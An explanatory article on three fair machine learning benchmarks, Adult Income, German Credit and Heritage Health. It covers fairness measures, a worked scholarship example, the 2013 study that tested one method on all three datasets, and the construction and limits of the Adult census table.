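# Adult Income, German Credit and Heritage Health as benchmarks for fair machine learning

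## What a fairness benchmark measures

Banks, employers and hospitals use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or extra care. A system that predicts well on average can still serve one group of people much worse than another. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study how to measure and reduce such differences. A fairness benchmark is a public dataset with a fixed prediction task and a fixed protected attribute, on which they compare methods for accuracy and fairness.

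The dataset is a table in which a row usually stands for one person and a column records one characteristic, such as age, occupation or savings. One column is the target, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, which here is either positive (1) or negative (0). Another is the protected attribute (many papers say "sensitive attribute"), a personal characteristic, such as sex or age, that defines the groups researchers compare when they measure fairness. A classifier is a rule that predicts the target from a person's other columns. Researchers fit the rule on some of the rows and test it on rows they held back.

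Researchers use three of these tables often. Adult Income, from a 1994 US census survey, is used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, most often with sex as the protected attribute. German Credit covers 1,000 bank loans from 1973 to 1975, and the task is to classify the borrowers as good or bad credit risks without favoring an age group. Heritage Health consists of Californian insurance claims released for a contest in 2011. Researchers use it to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital in a given year, again with age as the protected attribute.

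In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than two hundred datasets and found that the three most popular were Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, a table of criminal-risk scores. They also doubted that any of the three suits general-purpose testing. Researchers can choose different protected attributes within the same dataset, and the survey *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) lists work on Adult that protects age, sex or race. So a fairness score describes one pair of groups, one recorded outcome and one set of rows.

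### The measures

Let N be the number of people, yᵢ the recorded outcome of person i, and ŷᵢ ("y-hat") the classifier's prediction. Accuracy is the share of people whose prediction matches the record:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|y_i-\hat y_i\right|$$

Each wrong yes-or-no answer adds 1 to the sum. The formula also works with scores between 0 and 1, so a prediction of 0.8 for someone with a positive outcome counts as an error of 0.2. It comes from *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which tested one method on all three datasets.

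A classifier can be highly accurate without being useful. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of a classifier that always predicts that a person will not die in traffic in the coming year. It is nearly always right but has no value for judging risk. An accuracy figure is therefore informative only when compared with that of a majority-class baseline, a model that predicts the most common outcome for everyone and so uses no information about them.

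The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose recorded outcome is positive. It is a property of the data, before anyone has built a classifier:

$$b_g=\frac{\text{members of group } g \text{ with } y=1}{\text{members of group } g}$$

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups, A and B, in the share (or average score) of positive predictions:

$$\text{gap}=\left|\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}\hat y_i-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}\hat y_i\right|$$

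Here n is the size of each group. A classifier with a gap of zero satisfies demographic parity. Zemel and colleagues call the gap "discrimination", though it is only a difference between two averages. The formula doesn't use the recorded outcome y, so the gap doesn't measure whether the predictions were right.

Equalized odds brings the outcome back in. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, require that

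$$P(\hat y=1\mid A,\,y)=P(\hat y=1\mid B,\,y)\qquad\text{for } y=1 \text{ and for } y=0$$

Equalized odds requires a classifier to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. The true-positive rate is the share of people with a positive outcome (y = 1) whom the classifier correctly marks as positive. The false-positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome (y = 0) whom it wrongly marks as positive. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true-positive rates.

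All of these compare groups. Consistency compares individuals, and it descends from an idea of Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*: if two people are similar for the purpose of the task, their predictions should differ by no more than the people do. That requires someone to define how far apart two people are, which Dwork and colleagues admit is one of the hardest parts of their scheme. Consistency takes a shortcut. It finds each person's k nearest neighbors in the table and checks how closely the person's prediction matches the neighbors' average:

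$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{|\hat y_1-m_1|+|\hat y_2-m_2|+\dots+|\hat y_N-m_N|}{N}$$

Here mᵢ is the average prediction for the k nearest neighbors of person i: the sum of their predictions, divided by k.

Suppose a person gets a 1 and three of their five nearest neighbors also get a 1. The neighbors' average is 0.6, so the person adds 0.4 to the sum. *Fair Forests* (Raff, Sylvester and Mills, 2018) instead reports inconsistency, which is one minus consistency.

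The formula above is the one in AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring fairness. The formula printed in the 2013 original mistakenly subtracts the sum of the neighbors' predictions, instead of their average, and then divides the whole difference by k. With five neighbors and a classifier that predicts yes for everyone, each person then contributes |1 − 5| / 5 = 0.8, and consistency comes out at 0.2 even though everyone received the same prediction. The mistake may have been only in the printed formula. *iFair* (2018) mentions "a minor bug" in a footnote and compares the person with each neighbor separately before averaging the differences. This gives the same number as AIF360's formula for yes-or-no predictions, but can give a different one for scores. For example, someone with a score of 0.5 and two neighbors at 0 and 1 matches the neighbors' average exactly but differs from each neighbor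 by 0.5.

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, warn of this canceling-out. They also note that a person's result depends on who else is in the dataset, so it can change when the neighbors are replaced, even if the person's own prediction stays the same. The result also depends heavily on the distance used to find neighbors. *iFair*, for instance, leaves the protected attributes out of this search.

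### One hundred students

An invented example shows how the measures relate to each other. A college wants to award scholarships to students who will pass a hard exam. Group A and group B have 50 students each. Twenty students in A and ten in B will pass, so the base rates are 40% and 20%.

An ordinary classifier predicts a pass for 21 of the 50 students in group A and 10 of the 50 in group B. It is right about 39 students in A (15 who pass and 24 who fail) and 42 in B (6 who pass and 36 who fail), so its accuracy is 81%. The shares of positive predictions are 42% and 20%, a demographic parity gap of 22 percentage points. The classifier also violates equalized odds, since the true-positive rates are 15/20 in A and 6/10 in B, and the false-positive rates are 6/30 and 4/40.

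| Classifier | Accuracy | Predicted to pass, A / B | Parity gap | True-positive rate, A / B | False-positive rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | 42% / 20% | 22 points | 75% / 60% | 20% / 10% |
| Alternative | 81% | 30% / 24% | 6 points | 60% / 70% | 10% / 12.5% |
| Perfect | 100% | 40% / 20% | 20 points | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Majority-class baseline | 70% | 0% / 0% | 0 points | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

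The alternative classifier picks 15 students in A (12 correctly) and 12 in B (7 correctly). It makes exactly as many mistakes as the ordinary one, but its gap is about a quarter as large. Such pairs are common enough that researchers study them. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) find that searching roughly equally accurate models for the fairest one yields a much smaller disparity than picking one at random. This is a decent argument for benchmarks that report both accuracy and disparity, since accuracy alone would give the college no reason to prefer either classifier.

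The baseline predicts that all 100 students will fail, because most do, and is right 70 times. It has no parity gap, satisfies equalized odds because all four rates are zero, and has a perfect consistency of 1. Hardt and colleagues remark that a constant prediction trivially meets their criterion, and Dwork and colleagues say the same of theirs. But a college that used the baseline would award no scholarships. If the college chose by Delta, which is accuracy minus the parity gap, it would prefer the baseline (0.70) to the ordinary classifier (0.59). The problem also arises on the real datasets, where a constant prediction would have reached at least one top published score.

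A model with a zero demographic parity gap can be useless or, worse, can select carefully from one group and carelessly from another. For example, a college might choose ten students carefully from group A, all of whom pass, and ten at random from an equally large group B, of whom two can be expected to pass. Demographic parity would hold exactly. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without ill will when the training data contain few people from one of the groups.

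The example is also small, which limits how much its percentages can show. Only ten students in B pass, so changing one prediction among them moves the group's true-positive rate by ten percentage points. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) found that in small groups, standard measures often flag violations that are essentially noise, and therefore argues for statistical tests in place of single figures.

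### Why a perfect classifier has a gap

The perfect classifier in the table predicts a pass only for the 20 students in A and the 10 in B who pass. Because every prediction equals the outcome, the share of positive predictions in each group is that group's base rate. The classifier's gap is therefore 20 points, the difference between the base rates.

The college can close the gap only by accepting errors. Because the two groups are the same size, parity requires the same number of predicted passes in each. The actual numbers are 20 and 10, so making the predicted numbers equal takes at least ten wrong predictions. No classifier with a zero gap can therefore be more than 90% accurate on these students.

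The same arithmetic sets demographic parity against equalized odds. A group's share of positive predictions is its true-positive rate times its base rate, plus its false-positive rate times the rest. If both groups have the same true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), as equalized odds demands, then

$$\text{gap}=\left|(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,(b_A-b_B)\right|$$

This is zero only if the base rates are equal, or if the classifier predicts a pass as often for people who will fail as for people who will pass. So when base rates differ, the only classifiers that can meet both criteria are those whose predictions carry no information about the outcome, such as the majority-class baseline.

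Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out the perfect predictor, which they think can hardly count as discriminatory, since its predictions match what actually happened. Zemel and colleagues, whose own method aims at parity, list the problem among their open questions. The opposing argument is that the recorded outcomes may themselves be unfair. If the examiners marked group B more harshly, a classifier that reproduces the marks perfectly also reproduces the harshness, yet it satisfies equalized odds. The table of 100 students cannot show whether the 20-point difference comes from the students or the marking. *Classification* accepts this objection to equalized odds and adds that it applies much more widely, and that if nobody can agree on an adequate target, the right course may be to stop predicting it.

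### Why deleting the column does not help

An obvious remedy is to remove the protected attribute from the classifier's inputs. Suppose the ordinary classifier predicts a pass for every full-time student who took advanced math at school, and no one else. In group A, 42 of the 50 students are full-time, and in group B 20 are. Half of the full-time students in each group took advanced math, which gives the 21 predicted passes in group A and the 10 in group B.

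The rule doesn't use the group column, so deleting it changes none of the 100 predictions and leaves the 22-point gap in place. The gap arises because the rule uses hours of study, which are a proxy for group. Guessing "A" for every full-time student and "B" for every part-time one would be right 72 times out of 100, compared with about 50 for a coin flip. Consistency doesn't reveal the gap either. If distance depends on hours and math, the students nearest to each other get the same prediction, so the score is at or near 1.

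Real tables contain many more such columns. Hardt and colleagues call them redundant encodings, and Dwork and colleagues cite redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighborhoods, as a well-known case. A column that is a weak clue by itself can still matter in combination with others. *Classification* gives the example of web browsing, where a visit to one site reveals little about a person's sex but a full history reveals a good deal. If a classifier relied on the protected attribute, its predictions will tend to stay much the same after the attribute is removed, because other columns contain the same information. How far this goes depends on the table. Adult describes each person by 14 attributes, while Zemel and colleagues used 1,157 for Heritage Health. Deleting the protected column also makes it impossible to compute the gap.

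### Where a method can act

Methods that reduce the gap intervene at one of three stages. Some change the data before training, by giving certain people more weight or by recoding the columns into a fair representation, which hides the protected attribute while keeping what is useful for prediction. Others change the training, typically by adding a penalty for unfairness to the error that the model minimizes. The rest adjust the trained model's predictions, for instance by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

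## The 2013 study that tested one method on all three datasets

When researchers began to study discrimination in machine learning, around 2008, German Credit and Adult were already in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free online collection of datasets. German Credit was added in 1994 and Adult in 1996. Heritage Health came into use alongside them in 2013, when Zemel and colleagues tested one method for making predictions fairer on all three datasets.

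### From finding discrimination to preventing it

The earliest work looked for discrimination in past decisions. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (*Discrimination aware data mining*, 2008) studied rules of the form "people with these characteristics get this outcome" and tried out their analysis on German Credit. Each rule has a confidence, the share of people with those characteristics who get that outcome. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini), a longer version of the same work, gives an invented example in which 25% of the New Yorkers in a bank's records have a bad credit rating, but 75% of the black New Yorkers do. Adding race to the rule triples its confidence, so an analyst who has set the limit at a factor of three would flag the rule as discriminatory.

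The same approach can expose redlining when the records don't include race. For example, 95% of the residents in a neighborhood's records might have a bad rating, while 80% of the neighborhood is black according to the census. Even if all five of every 100 residents with a good rating were black, 75 of the 80 black residents, or 94%, would have a bad one. That is nearly four times the figure for the whole city.

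Credit was an obvious field for this, since US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or age. But German Credit was an imperfect fit, because the method examines records of decisions and the German outcome column shows whether borrowers repaid on time. Everyone in the table had received a loan, so a "bad" entry doesn't mean that the bank turned someone away.

In 2009 Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders took up a different problem, which was how to train a classifier on biased records without reproducing the bias. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, bring their early methods together and illustrate them with ten job applicants. The company hired four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. One remedy, "massaging", changes the recorded outcomes of a few borderline applicants until the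 two shares match. Another, which Calders and two co-authors had proposed in 2009, leaves the outcomes alone and gives each applicant a weight:

$$\text{weight}=\frac{\text{people in the group}\times\text{people with the outcome}}{\text{all people}\times\text{people in the group with the outcome}}$$

A hired woman gets a weight of (5 × 6) / (10 × 2) = 1.5 and a hired man 0.75. A rejected woman gets 0.67 and a rejected man 2. Each sex then counts as three hired and two rejected applicants, so a classifier that uses the weights learns from data with no gap in hiring rates between the sexes.

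Kamiran and Calders tested massaging on German Credit in 2009, with age as the protected attribute. Their 2011 paper uses Adult, also called Census Income, with sex as the protected attribute. In their copy of Adult, the share of high earners is 19.45 percentage points larger among men than among women. They also tried removing the protected attribute from the data given to a decision tree, a classifier made of successive yes-or-no questions. The demographic parity gap fell only from 11.09 to 9.32 points on German Credit, and on Adult it rose slightly, from 16.48 to 16.65. One of their methods, which duplicates the records of some borderline people in the training data and drops those of others, reduced the Adult gap to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

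### Recoding people as mixtures of prototypes

Zemel and colleagues wanted a fair representation that others could reuse. In their scenario, an impartial party, such as a regulator, recodes everyone's data, and a vendor builds a classifier after seeing only the recoded version. Cynthia Dwork co-wrote both this study and the earlier *Fairness Through Awareness*, whose method required someone to supply the distances between people and had no procedure for people outside the original dataset. The 2013 method learns a distance from the data and can recode new people.

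It does this with prototypes, which are invented people with the same columns as the real ones. The method replaces each real person's data with a list of shares that show how near the person is to each prototype. If d is the distance between person n and prototype k, and there are K prototypes, the share is

$$M_{nk}=\frac{e^{-d(n,k)}}{e^{-d(n,1)}+e^{-d(n,2)}+\dots+e^{-d(n,K)}}$$

A person's shares add up to 1. For example, if there are two prototypes, at distances 1 and 2 from the person, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27. Each prototype also has a score between 0 and 1, and the prediction for a person is the average of these scores, weighted by the shares. If the two prototypes have scores of 0.9 and 0.2, this person's prediction is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.71.

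Training moves the prototypes and adjusts their scores so as to make a three-part loss as small as possible:

$$L=A_zL_z+A_xL_x+A_yL_y$$

The fairness term, L_z, compares the two groups' average shares for each prototype and adds up the differences. L_x measures lost information as the squared error from rebuilding each person as a mixture of the prototypes. L_y penalizes wrong predictions, most heavily when they are confident. The three A's are weights that the researcher chooses. The terms can conflict. On Adult, a prototype that closely resembles many of the women and few of the men would lower L_x but raise L_z.

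The distance has adjustable weights for the columns, and these can differ between the groups, so the method needs to be given each person's group to recode that person's data. Zemel and colleagues give the example of one community where economics grades predict success at university and another where sports do. On Adult, the weight that differed most between women and men was for the column recording whether a person had never married.

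If L_z is zero, the groups have equal average shares for each prototype, so the demographic parity gap in average scores is zero too. This is because a group's average prediction is the sum, over all prototypes, of the group's average share times the prototype's score.

This argument applies to average scores and can fail when someone turns the scores into decisions. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.4, while half of group B scores 0.7 and the other half 0.1. Both groups average 0.4, but a bank that lends to everyone above 0.5 would lend to nobody in A and to half of B. The recoding therefore protects less against an arbitrary vendor than Zemel and colleagues hoped when they wrote that it could turn any classification algorithm into a fair one.

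Their tests of the recoding share this limitation. They trained a predictor to guess the protected attribute from the shares, and on all three datasets its accuracy fell well toward 0.5, the level of random guessing. But the predictor was linear. It only added up the shares with fixed weights, and such a predictor fails when the groups' average shares are equal. Zemel and colleagues acknowledge that the result is specific to this kind of predictor. They also report that women's and men's average shares on Adult differed by at most 0.0027 for any prototype, but this too only compares averages.

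In a further test, the 2013 study removed age from Adult, trained the method with sex as the protected attribute and income as the target, and then used the shares to predict age. Compared with predicting age from the original columns, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap fell by more than 97%. This is decent evidence that a recoding made for one task can be used for another, at least with a linear predictor.

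### The comparison and its two selection rules

The study compared the new method with three others. The first was ordinary logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's columns into a probability, without any adjustment for fairness. The second combined Kamiran and Calders's massaging with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the columns as independent evidence. The third was Kamishima and colleagues' 2011 version of logistic regression, which adds a penalty that grows as the predictions reveal more about the protected attribute.

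Each fairness method came in several versions or settings. Zemel and colleagues used validation rows to choose one version of each, then reported its results on separate test rows. They did this twice, once choosing the version with the smallest demographic parity gap and once the version with the largest Delta (accuracy minus the gap).

The first rule ignores accuracy, so a model that gives everyone the same score can rank first. Delta gives one point of accuracy the same weight as one point of gap. Zemel and colleagues say they focused on accuracy and the gap because earlier papers had measured both, but they don't argue for weighting them equally.

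Delta can also favor the majority-class baseline, as in the scholarship example. Because the baseline has no gap, a model that uses information about people can beat it only if

$$\text{accuracy}-\text{baseline accuracy}>\text{gap}$$

When most people in a dataset have the same outcome, a model that predicts that outcome for everyone is already fairly accurate. A more useful model can add little accuracy, so even a modest gap between groups in its predictions can make it score lower than the useless one.

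Zemel and colleagues also tried more settings for the new method than for its rivals. They tested 30 combinations of five weights on prediction errors and six weights on fairness, compared with five settings for the penalized logistic regression and four variants of the massaging method. The separate test rows guard against a lucky choice of settings, but the rivals might still have done better with a wider search.

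They set up the three datasets as follows:

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Target | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult Income | 45,222 | 14 | Income over $50,000 | Sex |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | 1,157 | Any days in hospital that year | Age, over 65 or not |

For the first two datasets, Zemel and colleagues followed precedent in choosing the protected attribute. They used age on German Credit, as Kamiran and Calders had. For sex on Adult, they cited Kamishima and colleagues and a 1996 paper on making a classifier more accurate by Ron Kohavi, one of the dataset's two donors. Heritage Health had no such precedent. The contest had asked for the number of days a patient would spend in hospital, and Zemel and colleagues write that they "simply" predicted whether a patient would spend any. They took the columns from Market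 Makers, the team that had won the contest's first milestone, and they give no reason in their main text for dividing the patients at age 65.

They concluded that their method could make the gap very small while keeping accuracy fairly high, on every dataset and under both rules. The massaging method did well on Adult but much worse on the larger Heritage Health data. Penalized logistic regression was steadier, though not as good overall. The new method also had the best consistency on each dataset, which they attributed to the information-preserving term L_x.

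The result held on datasets very different in size and subject, which counts in the method's favor. But the study did not include a majority-class baseline, so readers could see that the method was fairer than logistic regression but not how much more accurate it was than always predicting the most common class.

### How the comparison became a standard

The field was still small. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) describes the field's history as a test on 1,000 credit records followed by "a few pieces of work". With so little earlier work available, the 2013 study was easy to build on because it offered measures, competing methods and three datasets.

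In a paper first posted in 2017, Raff and colleagues called the three datasets "now-standard" and replicated the 2013 evaluation procedure. They compared their own decision trees with the scores that Zemel and colleagues had published for all four methods, rather than rerunning those methods. The conditions weren't the same, however. For example, their Heritage Health table had 149 columns, while the 2013 version had 1,157.

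They also worried that if everyone, including them, tested on the same few protected attributes, methods might end up fitted to those attributes. They therefore ran an additional test that treated each column of a dataset in turn as the protected attribute.

Researchers were still using the three datasets together in 2025. In *Learning Representational Disparities*, Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025) choose sex as the protected attribute on Adult and age on German Credit and Heritage Health, in each case "following" the 2013 paper, and compare their method with that paper's. They study human decisions that affect a later outcome, such as whether a housing agency gives someone a voucher and whether that person then finds a home. None of the three datasets contains both a decision and a later outcome, so they treat the recorded target as the decision and generate the later outcome artificially.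 On Adult, this means treating an income over $50,000 as something that a decision-maker awarded.

In one of their scenarios, the invented bias in the outcome exactly canceled the bias in the decision. The 2013 method equalized the decisions anyway, which left an 11-point gap in the outcome on Adult, while the new method left almost none. This shows a weakness of equalizing decisions without considering their effects, but the size of the gap depends on numbers the researchers chose.

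Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2025) also present the three datasets as fairness benchmarks in *FairContrast*. Their method pairs, for instance, a high-earning man with a randomly chosen high-earning woman and trains a neural network to represent the two alike. On Adult it reduced the gap from 18.6 to 2.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. But on Heritage Health they predict the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a measure of a patient's risk of dying within ten years, and divide age into nine groups. The 41-point gap that remained there therefore doesn't show how the method would do on the 2013 task.

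Papers also define the protected groups in German Credit differently. Tayebi and colleagues divide the borrowers at age 25, whereas *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares those between 25 and 60 with everyone younger or older.

### How often researchers use each dataset

Fabris and colleagues counted how often datasets appear in 558 articles on fairness from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021. Adult appears in 118 of them (21%), COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35 (6%). Only nine datasets appear in ten or more articles, and more than a hundred appear in just one.

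Heritage Health is in the survey but not among those nine. It is established mainly in fair representation learning, which the 2013 paper helped to start and to which both of the 2025 papers above belong. All three datasets can therefore be called standard in that specialty, but not in fairness research in general.

More recent counts cover narrower fields. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), which reviews software engineering studies, finds 48 uses of Adult, 37 of German Credit and 30 of COMPAS, reversing the earlier order of the last two. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) covers methods that train a model across many devices or institutions without pooling their data. Adult appears in 33 of its 48 works, or 69%, and the survey describes it as overused. These figures show that researchers kept using Adult after the criticism began, and *FairRF* (2026)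 tests on both Adult and German Credit. Because the surveys count different kinds of papers, they don't show whether Adult's share of the whole field has risen since 2021.

### Why researchers keep choosing them

Adult and German Credit are free to access. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which assembles a collection of fairness datasets, lists Adult and four versions of German Credit under open licenses but puts a question mark for the license of COMPAS. Software makes the two datasets even easier to use. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* takes its copies of both from the toolkit AIF360. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) uses the toolkit for Adult and four other tables and states that they need no further cleaning. But about 7% of the rows in the original Adult have missing values, so a researcher who loads a cleaned copy accepts someone else's decision about how to handle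 those people's records.

A fairness test also needs a protected attribute, which many public tables lack. *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees* (2024) gives this as the reason why Adult, German Credit and COMPAS are so common. It also calls them "ideal" for evaluating fairness methods because standard algorithms show bias on them. Unequal base rates explain much of this bias, since even a perfect classifier would give positive predictions to the groups at different rates. The popular datasets were therefore chosen partly because ordinary classifiers look unfair on them, so results on them may overstate how much fairness methods would achieve elsewhere.

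German Credit also benefits from being familiar. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (2018) uses it as the only example for all the definitions it covers. *Discrimination Discovery*, a lecture from the German computer science institute MPI-SWS, compares the dataset to Zachary's karate club, a tiny friendship network that appears throughout the study of networks.

The strongest incentive is probably comparison with earlier papers. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) describes a newer dataset, ACS Folktables, as the improved version of Adult, but includes Adult anyway "for parity with prior work". *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) uses Adult, COMPAS and a corrected German Credit partly because of a survey of the most common tasks, even though it says all three have problems "however standard" they are. It also adds tasks from the newer census data.

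A researcher who leaves out the old datasets has to rerun every rival method on the new ones and may be suspected of picking data that suit the method. Fabris and colleagues think that using the familiar datasets signals that researchers know the field's habits and didn't make up data to fit their algorithm. That is a sensible reason for an individual paper to include them, even if its authors would rather the field moved on.

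## Adult Income: predicting who earned over $50,000 in a 1994 US survey

Adult began as a general test of classifiers. Its creators, Ron Kohavi and Barry Becker, worked on data mining at the computer company Silicon Graphics. In his 1996 paper *Scaling Up the Accuracy of Naive-Bayes Classifiers*, Kohavi tested whether naive Bayes is as accurate as decision trees when there are many rows to learn from, since most earlier comparisons had used small databases. Adult was one of the larger tables in the experiment, and naive Bayes was less accurate than decision trees on it. A footnote describes the income task, but Kohavi doesn't mention anyone who needs the prediction.

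### How Kohavi and Becker made the table

The rows come from the March 1994 Current Population Survey. The US Census Bureau runs it every month in about 60,000 households to estimate employment and unemployment. Trained interviewers collect the answers, and people take part voluntarily. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the dataset's official page, Becker kept only people who were over 16, had an income above $100, worked at least an hour a week and had a survey weight above 1.

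That left 48,842 people and 14 columns. Eleven of the columns cover age, type of employer, occupation, weekly hours, marital status, race, sex, native country, capital gains, capital losses and "relationship", which is the person's position in the household. Two more cover education, one in words and one as a number from 1 to 16. The remaining column is the survey weight, fnlwgt.

Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, count 3,620 people (7.4%) whose type of employer, occupation or native country is missing. Many researchers drop them, which leaves 45,222 rows. But the dropped people were less likely than the rest to earn over $50,000. *The Adult dataset*, the University of Toronto's copy of the donors' notes, gives the share of high earners as 23.93% with these people and 24.78% without them, so only about 13% of the dropped people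 earned that much.

Fabris and colleagues point out that the meaning of fnlwgt, the column of survey weights, is unclear. The Census Bureau calculates such weights to make its sample match the population, so each should indicate how many Americans a person represents. But the weights in Adult add up to about 9.3 billion, more than the population of the world. Reading the last two digits of each weight as decimals would give a more believable 93 million.

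The weights are also hard to compare with each other. According to OpenML, a site for sharing datasets, people with similar characteristics should have similar weights only if they live in the same state, because the survey combines 51 separate state samples, and Adult has no column for state. Le Quy and colleagues leave fnlwgt out, as several earlier studies did, but a classifier given all 14 columns will use it as if it described the person.

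The Census Bureau also caps capital gains at $99,999 so that nobody can identify certain respondents from them. This probably does little harm here, because about 92% of the rows have no capital gain, and whether someone made $100,000 or $1 million from selling shares hardly matters when predicting if their income was over $50,000.

Errors in the income column are more serious because they change the target. Fabris and colleagues note that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, so someone who earned $52,000 but reported $49,000 counts as a low earner. It is also uncertain which kind of income the column measures. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), the page for a larger sister dataset, implies that Adult used "adjusted gross income", a tax figure that leaves out certain deductions, while the sister dataset used total personal income.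 According to the page, the two targets may behave differently.

Simple classifiers did well on Adult from the start. In the donors' notes, a rule based on a single column reached 80.5% accuracy, and Kohavi's cross between a decision tree and naive Bayes reached 85.9%. A majority-class baseline, which predicts that nobody earns more than $50,000, is right for 75.2% of the people with no missing values in their records. In 2021 a modern classifier reached 86.4% on a reconstructed version of the data. Almost all the differences in accuracy between useful methods therefore fall within about ten percentage points.

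### Base rates by sex and race

The full table has 32,650 men and 16,192 women. Women were close to half of the American workforce at the time, so Adult underrepresents them, and the donors don't explain why in their notes. About 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women earned more than $50,000, based on these counts and the 19.45-point difference between the sexes that Kamiran and Calders found.

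A perfect classifier would have the same gap. The way to close it with the fewest errors would be to predict a high income for another 19.45% of the women, the smaller group, and all of those predictions would be wrong. Those women are 6.4% of everyone in the table, so a classifier with no gap can be at most 93.6% accurate. Real classifiers reach only about 86%, so this limit doesn't by itself lower their accuracy.

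The race column has five values: White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. Fabris and colleagues call the combined class of Asians and Pacific Islanders outdated. The column also has no value for Hispanic people or for people of more than one race. About 12% of the Black people in the data earned more than $50,000, half the share in the whole table.

Most fairness methods need two groups, so researchers merge the five race values, but they do it in different ways. Le Quy and colleagues drop the rows with missing values, then compare the 38,903 white people with the 6,319 others. *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) instead puts Asians and Pacific Islanders in the "privileged" group with white people. Two papers that report a racial gap on Adult may therefore be comparing different groups.

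Researchers have to make a similar choice for age. Le Quy and colleagues compare people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older, which puts a 20-year-old student in the same group as a pensioner with a part-time job. If a classifier treated the young badly and the old well, the two effects could cancel out.

### How other columns reveal a person's sex

The relationship column includes the values Husband and Wife, so a classifier without the sex column can still infer the sex of everyone in these two categories. This probably helps explain why the gap on Adult didn't shrink when Kamiran and Calders removed sex from a decision tree's data.

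The 2024 paper that grouped Asians with white people has the same problem. It reduces Adult to eight columns and withholds age, sex and race from the classifier. Relationship is one of the five remaining columns, so the classifier can still tell husbands from wives.

Marital status is a weaker clue to a person's sex, since its categories apply to both men and women, though not equally often. Among the high earners in the sister dataset, Le Quy and colleagues found 1.7 times as many widows as widowers, but five times as many men as women among people living with a spouse. Working hours are another clue, since about seven times as many men as women in Adult work more than 40 hours a week, although the table has only twice as many men overall.

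Le Quy and colleagues also drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which columns depend on which. To keep the calculation manageable, they first simplified the columns, merging Husband and Wife into "married". This removed the most direct link between relationship and sex, so the diagram can't show how strong a proxy for sex the original relationship column is.

The diagram contains a link from sex to race. Le Quy and colleagues take this to suggest that a classifier made fair between the sexes would also be fair between races, and they cite an earlier study that found such an effect. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a classifier could predict high incomes equally often for men and women and still predict them mainly for white people of both sexes.

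### Who would need this prediction

Probably few people who know someone's occupation, working hours, marital status and capital gains would have to guess whether that person earns more than $50,000. A lender or a landlord would ask for a payslip. A marketing company might want to guess who is rich, and a tax office might compare predicted with declared incomes to decide whom to audit, but neither use has much to do with the reasons people give for studying fairness on Adult.

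These uses also differ in whether a prediction of high income is good for the person. It may lead a lender to offer a loan or the tax office to start an audit. Fairness papers usually treat the prediction as a benefit, and a demographic parity gap as women receiving less of it, although the prediction itself doesn't raise a woman's pay.

The same difficulty affects equal opportunity, which uses the recorded outcome. Without a decision that depends on the prediction, nobody can say what a high-earning woman loses when the classifier labels her a low earner, or whether that error is worse than labeling a low-earning man a high earner.

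Fabris and colleagues call the task contrived and think it has limited social usefulness. A researcher could reply that the task only serves to test methods, and that the data describes actual people whose sex, marriage, work and pay are related in the complicated ways a method would have to handle in practice. This is a fair defense of using Adult to test whether an algorithm runs as intended, but a weaker defense of the claim that a method which does well on Adult would make some real decision fairer.

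### Recovering the incomes in dollars

Adult records only whether a person's income was above $50,000, so researchers couldn't test another cut-off from this table alone. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) went back to the original survey to recover the exact incomes.

Ding and colleagues first had to find the right file, because the donors had named their source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several products. The documentation of the sister dataset led them to the Current Population Survey's annual supplement on income and work, which has more than 400 variables that might correspond to Adult's columns.

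For each column in Adult, they looked for survey variables that might correspond to it, translated the survey's codes into Adult's by hand, and matched every row in Adult to the most similar respondent in the survey. They accepted a variable only if every row had an exact match on it and all the variables they had already identified.

Thirteen of Adult's 15 columns (14 attributes and the target) matched the reconstruction exactly. Native country matched once Ding and colleagues recoded people from Russia and Guyana as "unknown". The column fnlwgt resembled one of the survey's weights but matched none of them. The reconstruction has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult, probably because the researchers couldn't apply the donors' filter on fnlwgt. The two datasets are similar enough that findings on one should generally hold for the other.

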